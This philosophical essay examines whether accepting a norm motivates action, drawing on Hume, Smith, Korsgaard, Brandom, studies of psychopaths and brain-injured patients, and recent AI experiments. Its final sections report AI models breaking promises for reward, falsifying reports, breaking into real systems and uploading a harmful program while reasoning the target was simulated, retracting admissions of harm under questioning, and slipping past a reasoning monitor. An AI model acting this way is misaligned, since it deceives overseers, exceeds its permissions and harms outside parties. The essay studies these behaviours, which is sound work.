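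The con man shows that people can know a norm without being moved by it, so premise 4 is plausible only if "recognise" means "accept". An inhumanist who argues that a superintelligence would follow our norms because it would understand them still needs to show that it would accept them.

Most of the philosophical literature is about moral judgements. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) points out, people also tend to feel moved when they judge that they have a reason to do something, or that it is the rational thing to do, so the same question arises for the norms of reason. For the paperclip machine, the judgement would be that it ought to give up its goal.

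### Beliefs and desires

On Hume's theory of motivation, Ruth's belief that she owes Tom her help can't get her out of bed on its own. She also needs a desire, such as a desire to keep her word, spare Tom trouble or avoid an awkward conversation. Law's *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* describes the theory as pretty standard in the philosophy of mind. Its supporters can accept that people who believe they have made a promise usually want to keep it. They deny only that having the belief guarantees having the desire.

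The best-known argument for the theory comes from Michael Smith and relies on an idea called direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the idea with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" and the basket contains margarine. The detective should correct his list, while the shopper should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's.

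Smith's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who is motivated to act has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that tends to last when the world doesn't match it, and that disposes the person to change the world until it does.
3. A belief tends to go away when the person sees that the world doesn't match it.
4. No single state can behave in both ways.
5. So having a goal means having a desire, and nobody is motivated without one.

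If Ruth believed that Tom's boxes were already in the van and then saw them in his hallway, she would stop believing it. If she wanted them in the van, seeing them in the hallway would lead her to pick one up.

Real beliefs and desires don't fit these descriptions exactly. David Sobel and David Copp give the example of a basketball fan who stops wanting his team to win as soon as it starts losing, and point out that people often hold on to beliefs against the evidence. Smith could reply that he is describing tendencies.

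A more serious objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Margaret Little, is that step 4 rules out only a state with both directions of fit towards the same thing. Ruth's state of mind could be both a belief that she ought to help Tom and a desire to help him. It would have to fit the facts about what she ought to do, and it would dispose her to change the facts about what she does. This is not contradictory, but it shows only that accepting a norm could include being moved by it, whereas premise 4 says that it always does.

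Opponents of Hume also appeal to experience. Russ Shafer-Landau describes a woman who enrols in law school because she has convinced herself, wrongly, that she wants to be a lawyer. He thinks her belief explains why she enrolled, because she never had the desire. A Humean can answer that she wanted something else, perhaps to please her parents. Neither side can easily prove its explanation from what she says, since people are unreliable judges of their own motives.

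Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009) adds a second claim to the theory, that reasoning can change a desire only if it starts from another desire. It also counts aversions as desires. Ruth's sense of duty might then be an aversion to letting people down, which would make her anxious when she thought of staying in bed and relieved when she reached Tom's door. Vivid images strengthen desires, so picturing Tom alone among his boxes might help, but only if she already had this aversion.

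If the paperclip machine worked in the way Sinhababu describes, no argument could stop it wanting paperclips unless it also wanted something else. But he presents his theory as a truth about human beings and thinks other kinds of agent might be different. This isn't much of a problem for defenders of orthogonality, who need only one possible agent that accepts a norm without being moved by it, while the inhumanists need there to be none. If Sinhababu is right about people, there are already sapient beings for whom accepting a norm is not enough to motivate them.

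### Internalists, externalists and the amoralist

According to the strictest form of motivational internalism, as Milevski (2016) states it, someone who sincerely judges that an option is the best available to her will be motivated to take it. This holds as a matter of conceptual necessity and without further conditions. On this view Ruth, as described, is impossible, because if she isn't motivated to go, she doesn't sincerely judge that she ought to. The view does allow for a weak-willed Ruth who is motivated to go but stays in her warm bed.

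Smith's main argument for some form of internalism is that motives closely follow judgements. Suppose Ruth sets off for Tom's house and finds a stranger collapsed in the street. She decides that helping him matters more than keeping her promise, and her inclination changes along with her judgement. We should expect this if judgement and motivation are necessarily connected.

Externalists, who deny the necessary connection, have to explain the change in some other way, and could say that Ruth has a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith replies that a good person wants to help her friend, and that someone who cared only about doing the right thing, whatever it happened to be, would have a moral "fetish". Sigrun Svavarsdottir answers that a general desire to be moral can lead Ruth from judging that she should help Tom to wanting to help him, and that the desire to help him can then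 last on its own. Her answer seems good enough to leave the argument undecided. It also fits the fact that moral judgements affect some people much more than others.

The externalists' favourite case is the amoralist. Bromwich (2013) observes that internalism is rooted in common-sense morality but seems to conflict with everyday examples of people, such as those with depression, who judge that they ought to do something but are not motivated to.

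Strict internalists have to explain what such people are doing if they aren't sincerely judging. According to Dung, the philosopher R. M. Hare answers that amoralists use "ought" in an "inverted commas" sense. When an amoralist says that he ought to keep a promise, he means something like "this is what people call an obligation".

That describes the con man well, but not someone who has been a loyal friend for years and then becomes severely depressed. If Ruth is that person, she still means what she always meant by "ought" and would give the same reasons for it. She has lost only the motivation to act on it.

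Cases like this lead many internalists to weaken the claim. According to conditional internalism, someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it if she meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal. Smith's condition is practical rationality, so anyone who makes the judgement is either motivated or practically irrational. He can accept that Ruth sincerely thinks she ought to help Tom and say that depression has interfered with her rationality.

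The weaker claim also helps with a puzzle at the centre of Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. It is plausible that moral judgements are beliefs, that they necessarily motivate, and that no belief motivates without a separate desire, but these three claims seem inconsistent. The inhumanists face the same puzzle, because they want the judgement "I ought to give up this goal" to be responsive to reasons, as a belief is, and also to motivate whoever makes it. Smith's solution is that a person who believes she ought to do something will come to want to do it if she is rational, but may not if she is irrational.

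For this to bind every agent, rationality must require particular desires, not just consistent ones. Smith once argued that a desire could be beyond reasoned criticism only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were beyond such criticism would share it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he says that the approach he took in the earlier book leads to a dead end, although he still thinks Hume was right about motivation. He now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent that can know the world and satisfy its desires in it. This brings him close to the constitutivists. However, an agent that fell short of his ideal could still be very good at satisfying its desires.

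### Reasons that can move a rational person

Christine Korsgaard's 1986 paper *Skepticism about Practical Reason* is the most influential defence of the conditional link. She agrees with the internalists that a consideration that could never lead anyone to act would not be a reason for action, but she thinks Humeans draw the wrong conclusion from this. Russell quotes her in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* as saying that claims about reasons "must be capable of motivating rational persons". They don't have to motivate someone who isn't responding to reason because of grief, fury, illness or something else. So Ruth's lack of interest doesn't show that she has no reason to help Tom.

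Korsgaard supports this with a point about means and ends. Suppose Ruth badly wants a coffee, knows the kettle is beside her, and doesn't reach for it. Hume would have to say that she doesn't really want the coffee or wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks she might be failing to respond to a reason she recognises. We can imagine a being that is excellent at working out what causes what and can name the best means to each of its ends, but is never moved to take them.

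If she is right, seeing that something is a means to one's end doesn't move anyone either, unless they are already disposed to take the means. This helps the inhumanists a little, since being moved by a reason against one's final goal is then no more mysterious than being moved to switch on a kettle. But an agent without the disposition to take the means to its ends would achieve nothing, and so would not be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, whereas an agent that is never moved by reasons against its final goal could achieve a great deal.

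Korsgaard also replies to Bernard Williams, who argued that a reason can move someone only by way of motives they already have. She suggests that every rational being already has the capacity to be moved by reasons that don't depend on its desires. Russell objects that Korsgaard never explains where the motivation comes from. She says a lot about what blocks it, such as rage or illness, but her only explanation of why a reason does move someone is that the person is rational. Korsgaard compares this with belief, where we don't ask for a special mechanism to explain why a rational person accepts the conclusion of a sound argument. Russell answers that actions change the world in a way that beliefs alone do not.

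He also compares rationality to flammability. If an object that normally burns fails to catch fire, we can look for the cause, and may find that it was damp. But telling someone that the object is flammable doesn't explain how flames set anything alight. Calling a person rational seems to explain her actions in much the same way. We can accept that some people are moved by reasons and still ask what makes them so, and whether a machine would have it.

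### What Brandom and Sellars provide

The inhumanists take their account of norms from Brandom and Sellars, so it is natural to look there for the missing explanation.

In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom models action on perception. A child learns to respond to red things by saying "that's red", which commits her to a claim. Action reverses the order, because an agent first acknowledges a commitment, such as "I shall help Tom", and then responds by doing something. Training gives people a reliable disposition to respond in both ways, but either disposition can fail. Someone may call a white wall pink in the evening light, and Ruth may acknowledge that she is to help Tom and stay in bed. Brandom can therefore explain weakness of will as a failure of this kind, without a special theory.

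Brandom also rejects Hume's claim that all practical reasoning needs a desire. A bank clerk can reason "I am going to work at the bank, so I shall wear a tie" whether or not he wants to wear one, and Ruth can reason "I promised, so I shall help Tom" whether or not she wants to help. Brandom thinks these are good inferences as they stand. But they concern what Ruth is entitled to conclude. Whether she then helps Tom depends on her disposition to act on the commitments she acknowledges, which the account takes for granted. People get this disposition from parents, teachers and friends who object to broken promises. A machine would have to get it from its training or design, and someone could build one that learned to acknowledge commitments in words but not to act on them.

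Sellars ties norms more closely to the will. On his view, someone who says that people ought to keep their promises is expressing an intention shared with a community, roughly "we shall keep our promises". An intention already disposes a person to act, so anyone who really accepts the "ought" has some tendency to keep her word. If Ruth has no such tendency, she doesn't share the intention and is only reporting what other people intend.

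This would give the inhumanists the connection they need between accepting a norm and being moved by it. But it does so by making the motive part of accepting the norm, so it can't also explain how an agent without the motive would come to accept the norm. Sellars presupposes a "we" to which the agent already belongs. A paperclip machine could study a community's shared intentions in detail and use them to predict what its members will do, without sharing those intentions. An argument might show the machine that it would be better off as a member, but if it joined for that reason, membership would be just a means of getting paperclips.

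### Seeing what is worth pursuing

Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, have a more direct argument against orthogonality. Dung sets out a version that he finds in Häggström's work:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Reasoners can discover these truths, and a superintelligence would therefore know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
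4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it morally ought to do.

A realist can support step 2 by comparing morality with mathematics. A machine able to take over the world would surely have worked out calculus, and it would be odd if it were brilliant at every subject except morality. Dung reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has offered historical evidence for a link between intellect and moral insight: very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. That evidence is weak, because many of the scientists who opposed Hitler were Jewish and had urgent reasons of their own, and because the scientists were human beings who already cared about other people.

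Both of the main philosophical assumptions have substantial support among specialists. In the 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. It would be lower still for the strict internalism in step 3, because many internalists accept only a conditional form.

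Dung thinks the argument fails even if strict internalism is true. He points out that internalism is a claim about when we may say that someone is making a moral judgement, not a prediction about what moral judgements will cause. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then, without hesitating, turns everyone into paperclips. Strict internalism allows for this and implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement when it spoke, which Dung remarks "is not comforting".

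The argument is valid, as a realist may point out, because step 2 says that the machine knows the moral truths, and nobody can know something without judging it to be true. But if making a moral judgement includes being motivated, then the claim that every superintelligence would make moral judgements already assumes that every superintelligence would have moral motives, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The comparison with mathematics no longer supports step 2, because a machine can be excellent at calculus without any particular motive. It supports only the claim that a superintelligence would know what people mean by "wrong" and could apply the word as well as any philosopher.

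Dung also answers the objection that people often change their final goals after thinking about them. He suggests that the right human comparison for the goal of making paperclips may be a basic drive, such as the drive to eat. The case of a hunger striker supports this comparison. She can refuse food on principle for weeks, but she stays hungry and needs some other motive to hold out. A machine with one final goal would have no such motive.

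Dung's positive case is more tentative. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a system by rewarding it according to some measure, and they can get a system to score very well on almost any measure they choose. Programs trained this way to play video games sometimes move in circles forever because doing so collects points. Dung treats the reward measure as roughly the system's final goal. He leaves open whether engineers could train very broad abilities using just any measure, and a system trained on rewards might also pursue something other than the reward. The evidence still counts against the idea that competence alone gives a system sensible goals.

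In a 2010 paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, David Chalmers connects expectations about AI with the disagreement between Hume and Kant. On a broadly Humean view, intelligence and values are independent, so people who build a superintelligence have to worry about which values it gets. On a broadly Kantian view, a sufficiently rational system might reason its way to morality, which leaves more room for hope. But Korsgaard's Kantian view implies only that reasons move an agent in so far as it is rational, where being rational includes taking account of reasons about ends. Someone who hopes for a moral superintelligence on Kantian grounds therefore has to show that great intelligence also brings that kind of rationality.

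### The dilemma for premise 4

The inhumanists have to choose between a conditional link and a strict one, and neither gives them their conclusion.

If recognising a norm moves an agent only under certain conditions, a machine might accept that it ought to give up making paperclips and not be moved, because it fails to meet those conditions. In people, the usual obstacles are things like depression and exhaustion, which also make them worse at getting what they want. A practically irrational machine need not be feeble in general, because it could be unresponsive to reasons against its final goal while everything else in it worked perfectly. An inhumanist may call such a machine irrational, and Bostrom can agree, because he left room for agents that are highly intelligent without being fully rational.

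If the link between accepting a norm and being moved by it is strict, a machine that isn't moved hasn't accepted the norm. Premise 4 is then true by definition, but the earlier premises become harder to defend. To count as sapient, a machine now needs certain motives as well as the ability to follow arguments and keep track of what everyone is committed to. It is much less plausible that a machine must be sapient in this sense to be a great chemist or general, and a machine that isn't could still have the goal of making paperclips.

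A strict link would also guarantee little, because the motive might be weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contemporary philosophers seem to agree that moral motivation does not ordinarily override other motives. Suppose a machine accepts that it ought to keep its promises, and this moves it exactly as much as the prospect of one extra paperclip. It will keep a promise if it loses no paperclips by doing so, but not if it would lose two. The machine satisfies strict internalism, but nobody should rely on its word. The inhumanists' conclusion requires the norms of reason to outweigh every other motive in the end, which is a far stronger claim than any the internalists defend.

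### Failing every time

The inhumanists' best answer is that nobody can have commitments while always failing to act on them. If Ruth lets Tom down once, he can call it a lapse. Suppose instead that she has never kept a promise when it was inconvenient, has never felt bad about it, and makes no effort to do better. Her friends learn to ignore her when she says "I promise". On Brandom's account they are right to, because her words no longer work as a promise. Weakness of will makes sense only where people mostly act on their commitments.

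This answer doesn't rely on a definition, and it avoids the objection about depression, since Ruth can lose all her motivation for a while and still have a history of keeping her word. It does raise a difficulty for one kind of imagined machine, which sincerely accepts a great many norms but is never moved by any of them, because such a machine would only be producing sentences about norms.

The paperclip machine could instead act on almost everything it accepts. It could correct its sums, drop refuted theories, pay its suppliers on time and abandon factories that a critic had shown to be inefficient. The only judgement it would fail to act on is that making paperclips is not worth doing. Similarly, a woman may keep all her promises to other people for forty years but never keep her promise to herself to give up smoking.

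An inhumanist can point out that the smoker shows other signs of accepting that she ought to stop. She hides her cigarettes, feels ashamed and tries again every January. If she did none of this, we might doubt that she meant it. We could reasonably ask for similar signs from the machine. But if it showed none, we would conclude that it didn't accept the judgement, and that conclusion applies the strict link again, this time to a single norm.

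The machine can also remove the conflict in its record by changing what it says, as when its questioner caught it ignoring objections, and still honour its other commitments. Its critics might then refuse to recognise it as a partner in discussing its goal. That would put pressure on the machine if it valued their recognition for its own sake. If it valued recognition only as a means to paperclips, it would weigh the trade it would lose against the paperclips it would gain.

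## People and machines that know a norm and do not follow it

A person who accepted a norm and felt no inclination to follow it would be a counterexample to premise 4. Philosophers have looked for such people among psychopaths and patients with brain injuries, and researchers have recently recorded AI models acting against standards that the models had stated. In every case it is hard to establish that the person or machine really accepted the norm. It is also hard to tell a complete lack of motivation to follow the norm from motivation too weak to act on.

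### What psychopaths judge to be wrong

Psychopaths tend to be charming, dishonest and impulsive, and to feel little empathy or guilt. They look like real amoralists if they can tell right from wrong, but an early study by the psychologist James Blair suggested that they can't.

Blair gave a small group of imprisoned psychopaths a task that psychologists had designed for children. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, explains that children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. The psychopaths did not reliably make this distinction. They tended to treat every rule as one that nobody could waive, although someone who saw morality as mere convention should have treated even moral rules as ones that an authority could waive. Blair's explanation was that they wanted to look reformed so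 that they would be released sooner.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, 23 other offenders from the same centre and 35 healthy men. One dilemma was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. All three groups were less willing to do harm by physical contact, as in this case, than by something like flipping a switch, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths. The psychopaths therefore gave ordinary answers despite unusually flat emotional responses.

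A sample of fourteen psychopaths is too small to show that the groups do not differ. On four of the dilemmas about harming one person to help others, the psychopaths were 20 to 40 percentage points more willing to do the harm, which could be chance or a real difference. The dilemmas were also worded "Would you...?", so participants answered what they would do, not what they thought was right. On a second questionnaire, they answered directly how important it is to keep a promise to a friend or not to steal, and the groups' scores were again similar.

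The title's claim that psychopaths "don't care" about right and wrong has less support than its claim that they "know" the difference. Cima and colleagues inferred that the psychopaths didn't care from their crimes and flat emotions, without measuring how motivated they were to do right. But 35% of the other offenders had committed murder, compared with 29% of the psychopaths. Men with normal stress responses had committed equally serious crimes, so the crimes alone can't show that someone had no motive to refrain.

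In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl gave 109 imprisoned offenders a modified version of Blair's task. They told the men that exactly half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules, so nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. A man's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts. The researchers concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

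Levy objects that the later study tested something else. Blair had asked the men what they thought was wrong, while the later study asked what most people would think. An anthropologist can answer the second question about a society whose morality she rejects. Levy also points out that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the results, as we would expect if the men were working out how other people use moral words. Men who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy test did somewhat worse.

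This objection doesn't depend on strict internalism. Levy predicts that psychopaths would say that some moral rules don't bind them if they were asked the right questions and had nothing to gain by seeming good. They would then be like the con man, who knows a norm without accepting it. If they sincerely said that the rules did bind them, Levy would be wrong, and psychopaths would be much better evidence against premise 4.

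A study of American online workers comes close to testing whether people high in psychopathy ignore moral norms they accept. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, the study asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. To the extent that their own standards differ, they are not ignoring a norm they accept.

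The moral understanding of people with psychopathy may also be impaired in some areas and intact in others. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* distinguishes between hurting people physically and frightening them, and reports that psychopathy particularly affects judgements about causing emotional distress. Studies that use standard dilemmas, which are mostly about who should die, could easily miss this.

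*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in moral dilemmas and at 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning. Squaring these figures suggests that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in decisions and about 1% of the variation in reasoning. Such small effects make it unlikely that most psychopaths fail to understand morality in general. However, the dilemma studies counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as the unusual answer, and many philosophers think that answer is right.

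Some evidence suggests a gap between judgement and motivation. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a 2021 paper on psychopathy and moral decisions, describes findings that people with more psychopathic traits are more likely to choose to sacrifice someone but no more likely to judge that doing so is right. These people also find moral conflicts less unpleasant. But a less unpleasant conflict is still somewhat unpleasant, so the findings fit a weak motive at least as well as none.

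### Judgement after brain damage

Patients who behaved normally until an injury are a more promising example, because they learned moral words in the usual way. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers cite people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, as evidence against strict internalism. The most famous is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his skull in 1848. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his collaborators studied later patients and called their condition "acquired sociopathy".

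These patients can keep high general intelligence and still make disastrous decisions. The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003) that they judge correctly what they ought to do but are not motivated to do it. In her view, internalists must either weaken their claim until it is no longer interesting or keep a substantial claim that the patients show to be false.

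Michael Cholbi replied that the patients don't have moral beliefs, so their lack of motivation is no problem for internalism. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answered that Cholbi's own commitments force him to explain their behavior by attributing moral beliefs to them. Her answer has the advantage of treating the patients' beliefs like anyone else's. If a man says that stealing is wrong, and explains why, both before and after an injury, the injury alone is no reason to think he has stopped believing it.

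Their moral judgement is not completely intact, though. Cima and colleagues report that in earlier research these patients judged most dilemmas as other people do, but were more willing to harm someone directly for a greater benefit to others. This difference makes it harder to claim that the injury removed only their motivation, but it doesn't show that they have no moral beliefs.

Even if Roskies is right about what her patients believe, they are evidence only against a strict link between moral judgement and motivation. Smith can say that they are practically irrational, especially since many of them also neglect their own interests. A man who judges that he should keep his job, wants to keep it and still doesn't turn up has a general problem with acting on his judgements. The imagined paperclip machine fails to act on just one of its judgements, and patients like him don't show that such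 a narrow failure is possible.

### Models that break a promise for a reward

Researchers can run experiments on AI models that they could never run on people. They can make two copies of one model, give each copy a different belief, and compare what the copies do.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of a training run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. It used reinforcement learning, with an automated grader to score the model's work. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or what it believed the grader would reward.

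They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, which claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
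|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the company's leaders regard any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then planned to make the promise and break it, and wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way.

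The late version could tell what its promise required, because it kept the promise 91% of the time when it expected a reward for honesty. This knowledge did not determine what it did, and further training in useful skills made its behaviour depend more on the expected reward. But a con man, who knows the norm without accepting it, would behave the same way. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a capable system can know a norm without being guided by it, but weak evidence that it can do so while accepting the norm.

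It also can't show that reward was the model's final goal, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include models that please the grader as a means to something else. We can't infer from their results how released versions of o3 behave either, since those versions went through safety training.

### Models that explain the norm away

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, spanning seven security test runs, in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Each model was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. A later search of about 481 million records found no other incidents as serious.

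Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, uploaded a harmful program to a public software library. Early on, it reasoned that doing this to the real library would be a real attack and would not be okay. In the same passage, it concluded with fair confidence that the internet around it was a simulation, and it went ahead. Fifteen outside systems installed the program. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to check it.

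Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Fresh copies of the model judged 79% of the same evidence to be a sign of a real system when Anthropic showed it to them one piece at a time. During the incident, the model clearly described its surroundings as real in only about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic then replayed the incident from various points with altered evidence. In replays from just before the model committed to the upload, stronger signs that the target was real raised the rate at which the model mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still continued in about 45% of replays, as often as before. When Anthropic added a line explicitly identifying the target as a live system on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

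The model also tended to continue with its plan when asked for its reasons, changing only its answer, like the imagined paperclip machine under questioning. When it admitted that it might be doing some harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

Anthropic also examined an unreleased research model of roughly equal ability, which had broken into the systems of unrelated organisations. When asked, the model said in 225 of 300 trials that it would stop if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 of those 225, it then carried on. Usually it first argued that the target was simulated or narrowed what it was doing, which makes its behaviour less clearly hypocritical. Similarly, a man who says he would never shoot at a real person does not break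 his word by firing at what he believes is a dummy. If he ignored signs that it was breathing, his fault is in how he formed that belief.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and says the models were also reckless. It found some signs inside the research model that the model was constructing excuses, but in only 10 of the 210 trials. The tools that detected these signs also sometimes produce made-up explanations. It remains uncertain whether the models knew better at some level.

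Anthropic mentions a simpler case, in which Claude Fable 5 described price fixing as unethical and then rationalised doing it in a business test. This is closer to a conflict between a stated norm and an action, because the model had already called the practice itself wrong. But it is only one example, and the rationalisation may mean that the model had changed its judgement about the case.

The inhumanists expect reasoners to correct one another, and the incidents give them some support. When Anthropic suggested to the research model that its reasoning was biased, the model conceded this at least in part every time, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and concluded that it was on the real internet. But criticism works only if the critics don't accept the same faulty reasoning. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour,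 and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the argument for a simulation.

### Whether the models recognised anything

An inhumanist can say that none of these models recognised a norm. People often write that deception is wrong, and a language model trained on their writing will produce similar sentences. On this view, the model's subsequent behaviour would not be evidence for or against premise 4.

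One way to test whether a model has grasped a norm is to see whether its behaviour changes with the facts that the norm depends on. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it knew was real, assuming that the exercise allowed it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model stopped in 5.5% of replays after it found a real company's name, and in none when Anthropic replaced the name with an invented one. These models were doing more than repeating a phrase about respecting other people's property, since their behaviour depended on whether the property was really someone else's.

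The trouble for critics of premise 4 is that the same evidence suggests the norm had some motivating force. A model that stops when it learns that an attack is unauthorised seems to be moved by the norm as well as aware of it. The excuses may point the same way. Someone who was completely indifferent to her promise would have no need to persuade herself that her friend didn't want help. (A language model might also produce excuses simply because people so often do.)

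If so, the incidents are better evidence that a norm can have too little force than that it can have no force. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If the model had taken three more steps after the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. A norm with this little force would satisfy strict internalism but not support the inhumanists' conclusion.

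A clean counterexample to premise 4 would need evidence of acceptance that doesn't come from the behaviour in question. A model might condemn price-fixing by other companies, apply the same standard to unfamiliar cases, and change its verdict only when given a good reason, all while expecting no reward for sounding ethical. If it then fixed prices itself, showing no reluctance and not disputing that this was wrong, an inhumanist who still denied that it had accepted the norm would have to say what else acceptance requires. If the only answer were "being moved by it", no experiment could count against the denial.

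The condition about rewards is as hard to meet with models as it was with Blair's prisoners. Højmark and colleagues found that models can recognise a test and choose the option they think the testers want. If a model keeps a promise only to please a grader, its behaviour won't reveal this until its beliefs about the grader change. Anthropic ran a simpler test, telling Mythos 5 that its answer was a private note its operators would not read. The model then admitted possible harm in 27% of answers, up from 13%. Levy expects psychopaths to behave less morally in private, whereas this model was slightly more candid, although about a fact rather than a norm.

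### How freely models' goals vary

The orthogonality thesis would be easier to believe if engineers could give one capable system any goal they chose. Højmark and colleagues did something like this on a small scale, as a check on their method. They made three versions of one model, gpt-oss-120b, that prioritized the grader, the users and OpenAI's leaders respectively. They then tested whose preferences each version followed when these parties disagreed about trivial points of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks.

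The versions trained to please the grader and the leaders favoured them in all four kinds of test. The version trained to please users favoured users in only one. In the other three, it leaned slightly towards the grader when the grader and the users disagreed. The researchers point out that the original model already leaned towards the grader and tended to put OpenAI's policies above users' requests. The lean shrank as the training became more varied, so they think a better version is possible.

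This fits the cautious wording of the thesis better than the idea that a model can simply be given any goal. Similar training can give one model different priorities, but its existing tendencies make some priorities harder to instil than others. The experiment was also modest, since it tested whose preference about quotation marks the model would follow, which is very different from giving it an overriding goal such as making paperclips.

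Comparisons between Anthropic's models also suggest that better behaviour came at least partly from training for it, and did not simply follow from greater intelligence. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In a separate test, Anthropic found that more training aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right, so the 30% rate is weak evidence of what they would do to real systems.

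Other results suggest that a model's tendencies come in clusters. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests. This version was also much more inclined to write lists in the way it thought the grader preferred, though list style has nothing to do with cheating. The average shift towards the grader's presumed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Similar training raised it only from 2 to 15 points in another model, Kimi K2.5, so the effect varies a lot between models.

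Earlier studies found that teaching models to cheat openly makes them behave badly in response to unrelated requests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect is weaker if the training instructions ask for the behaviour that the grader will reward, so that the model is no longer going against what anyone intended. The same act therefore affects a model differently depending on whether the model had permission. This is further evidence that models represent norms in a way that affects what they do, and don't just recite them.

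Clusters count against the idea that each of a model's values can vary independently. They support the inhumanists only if the values in a cluster belong together for good reasons. The model may have learned to link cheating on a test with other bad behaviour from human writing, in which the same characters tend to do both. Different training might produce different clusters. In these experiments, training also made the models behave worse as easily as a good argument might have made them behave better, and they could still write programs throughout.
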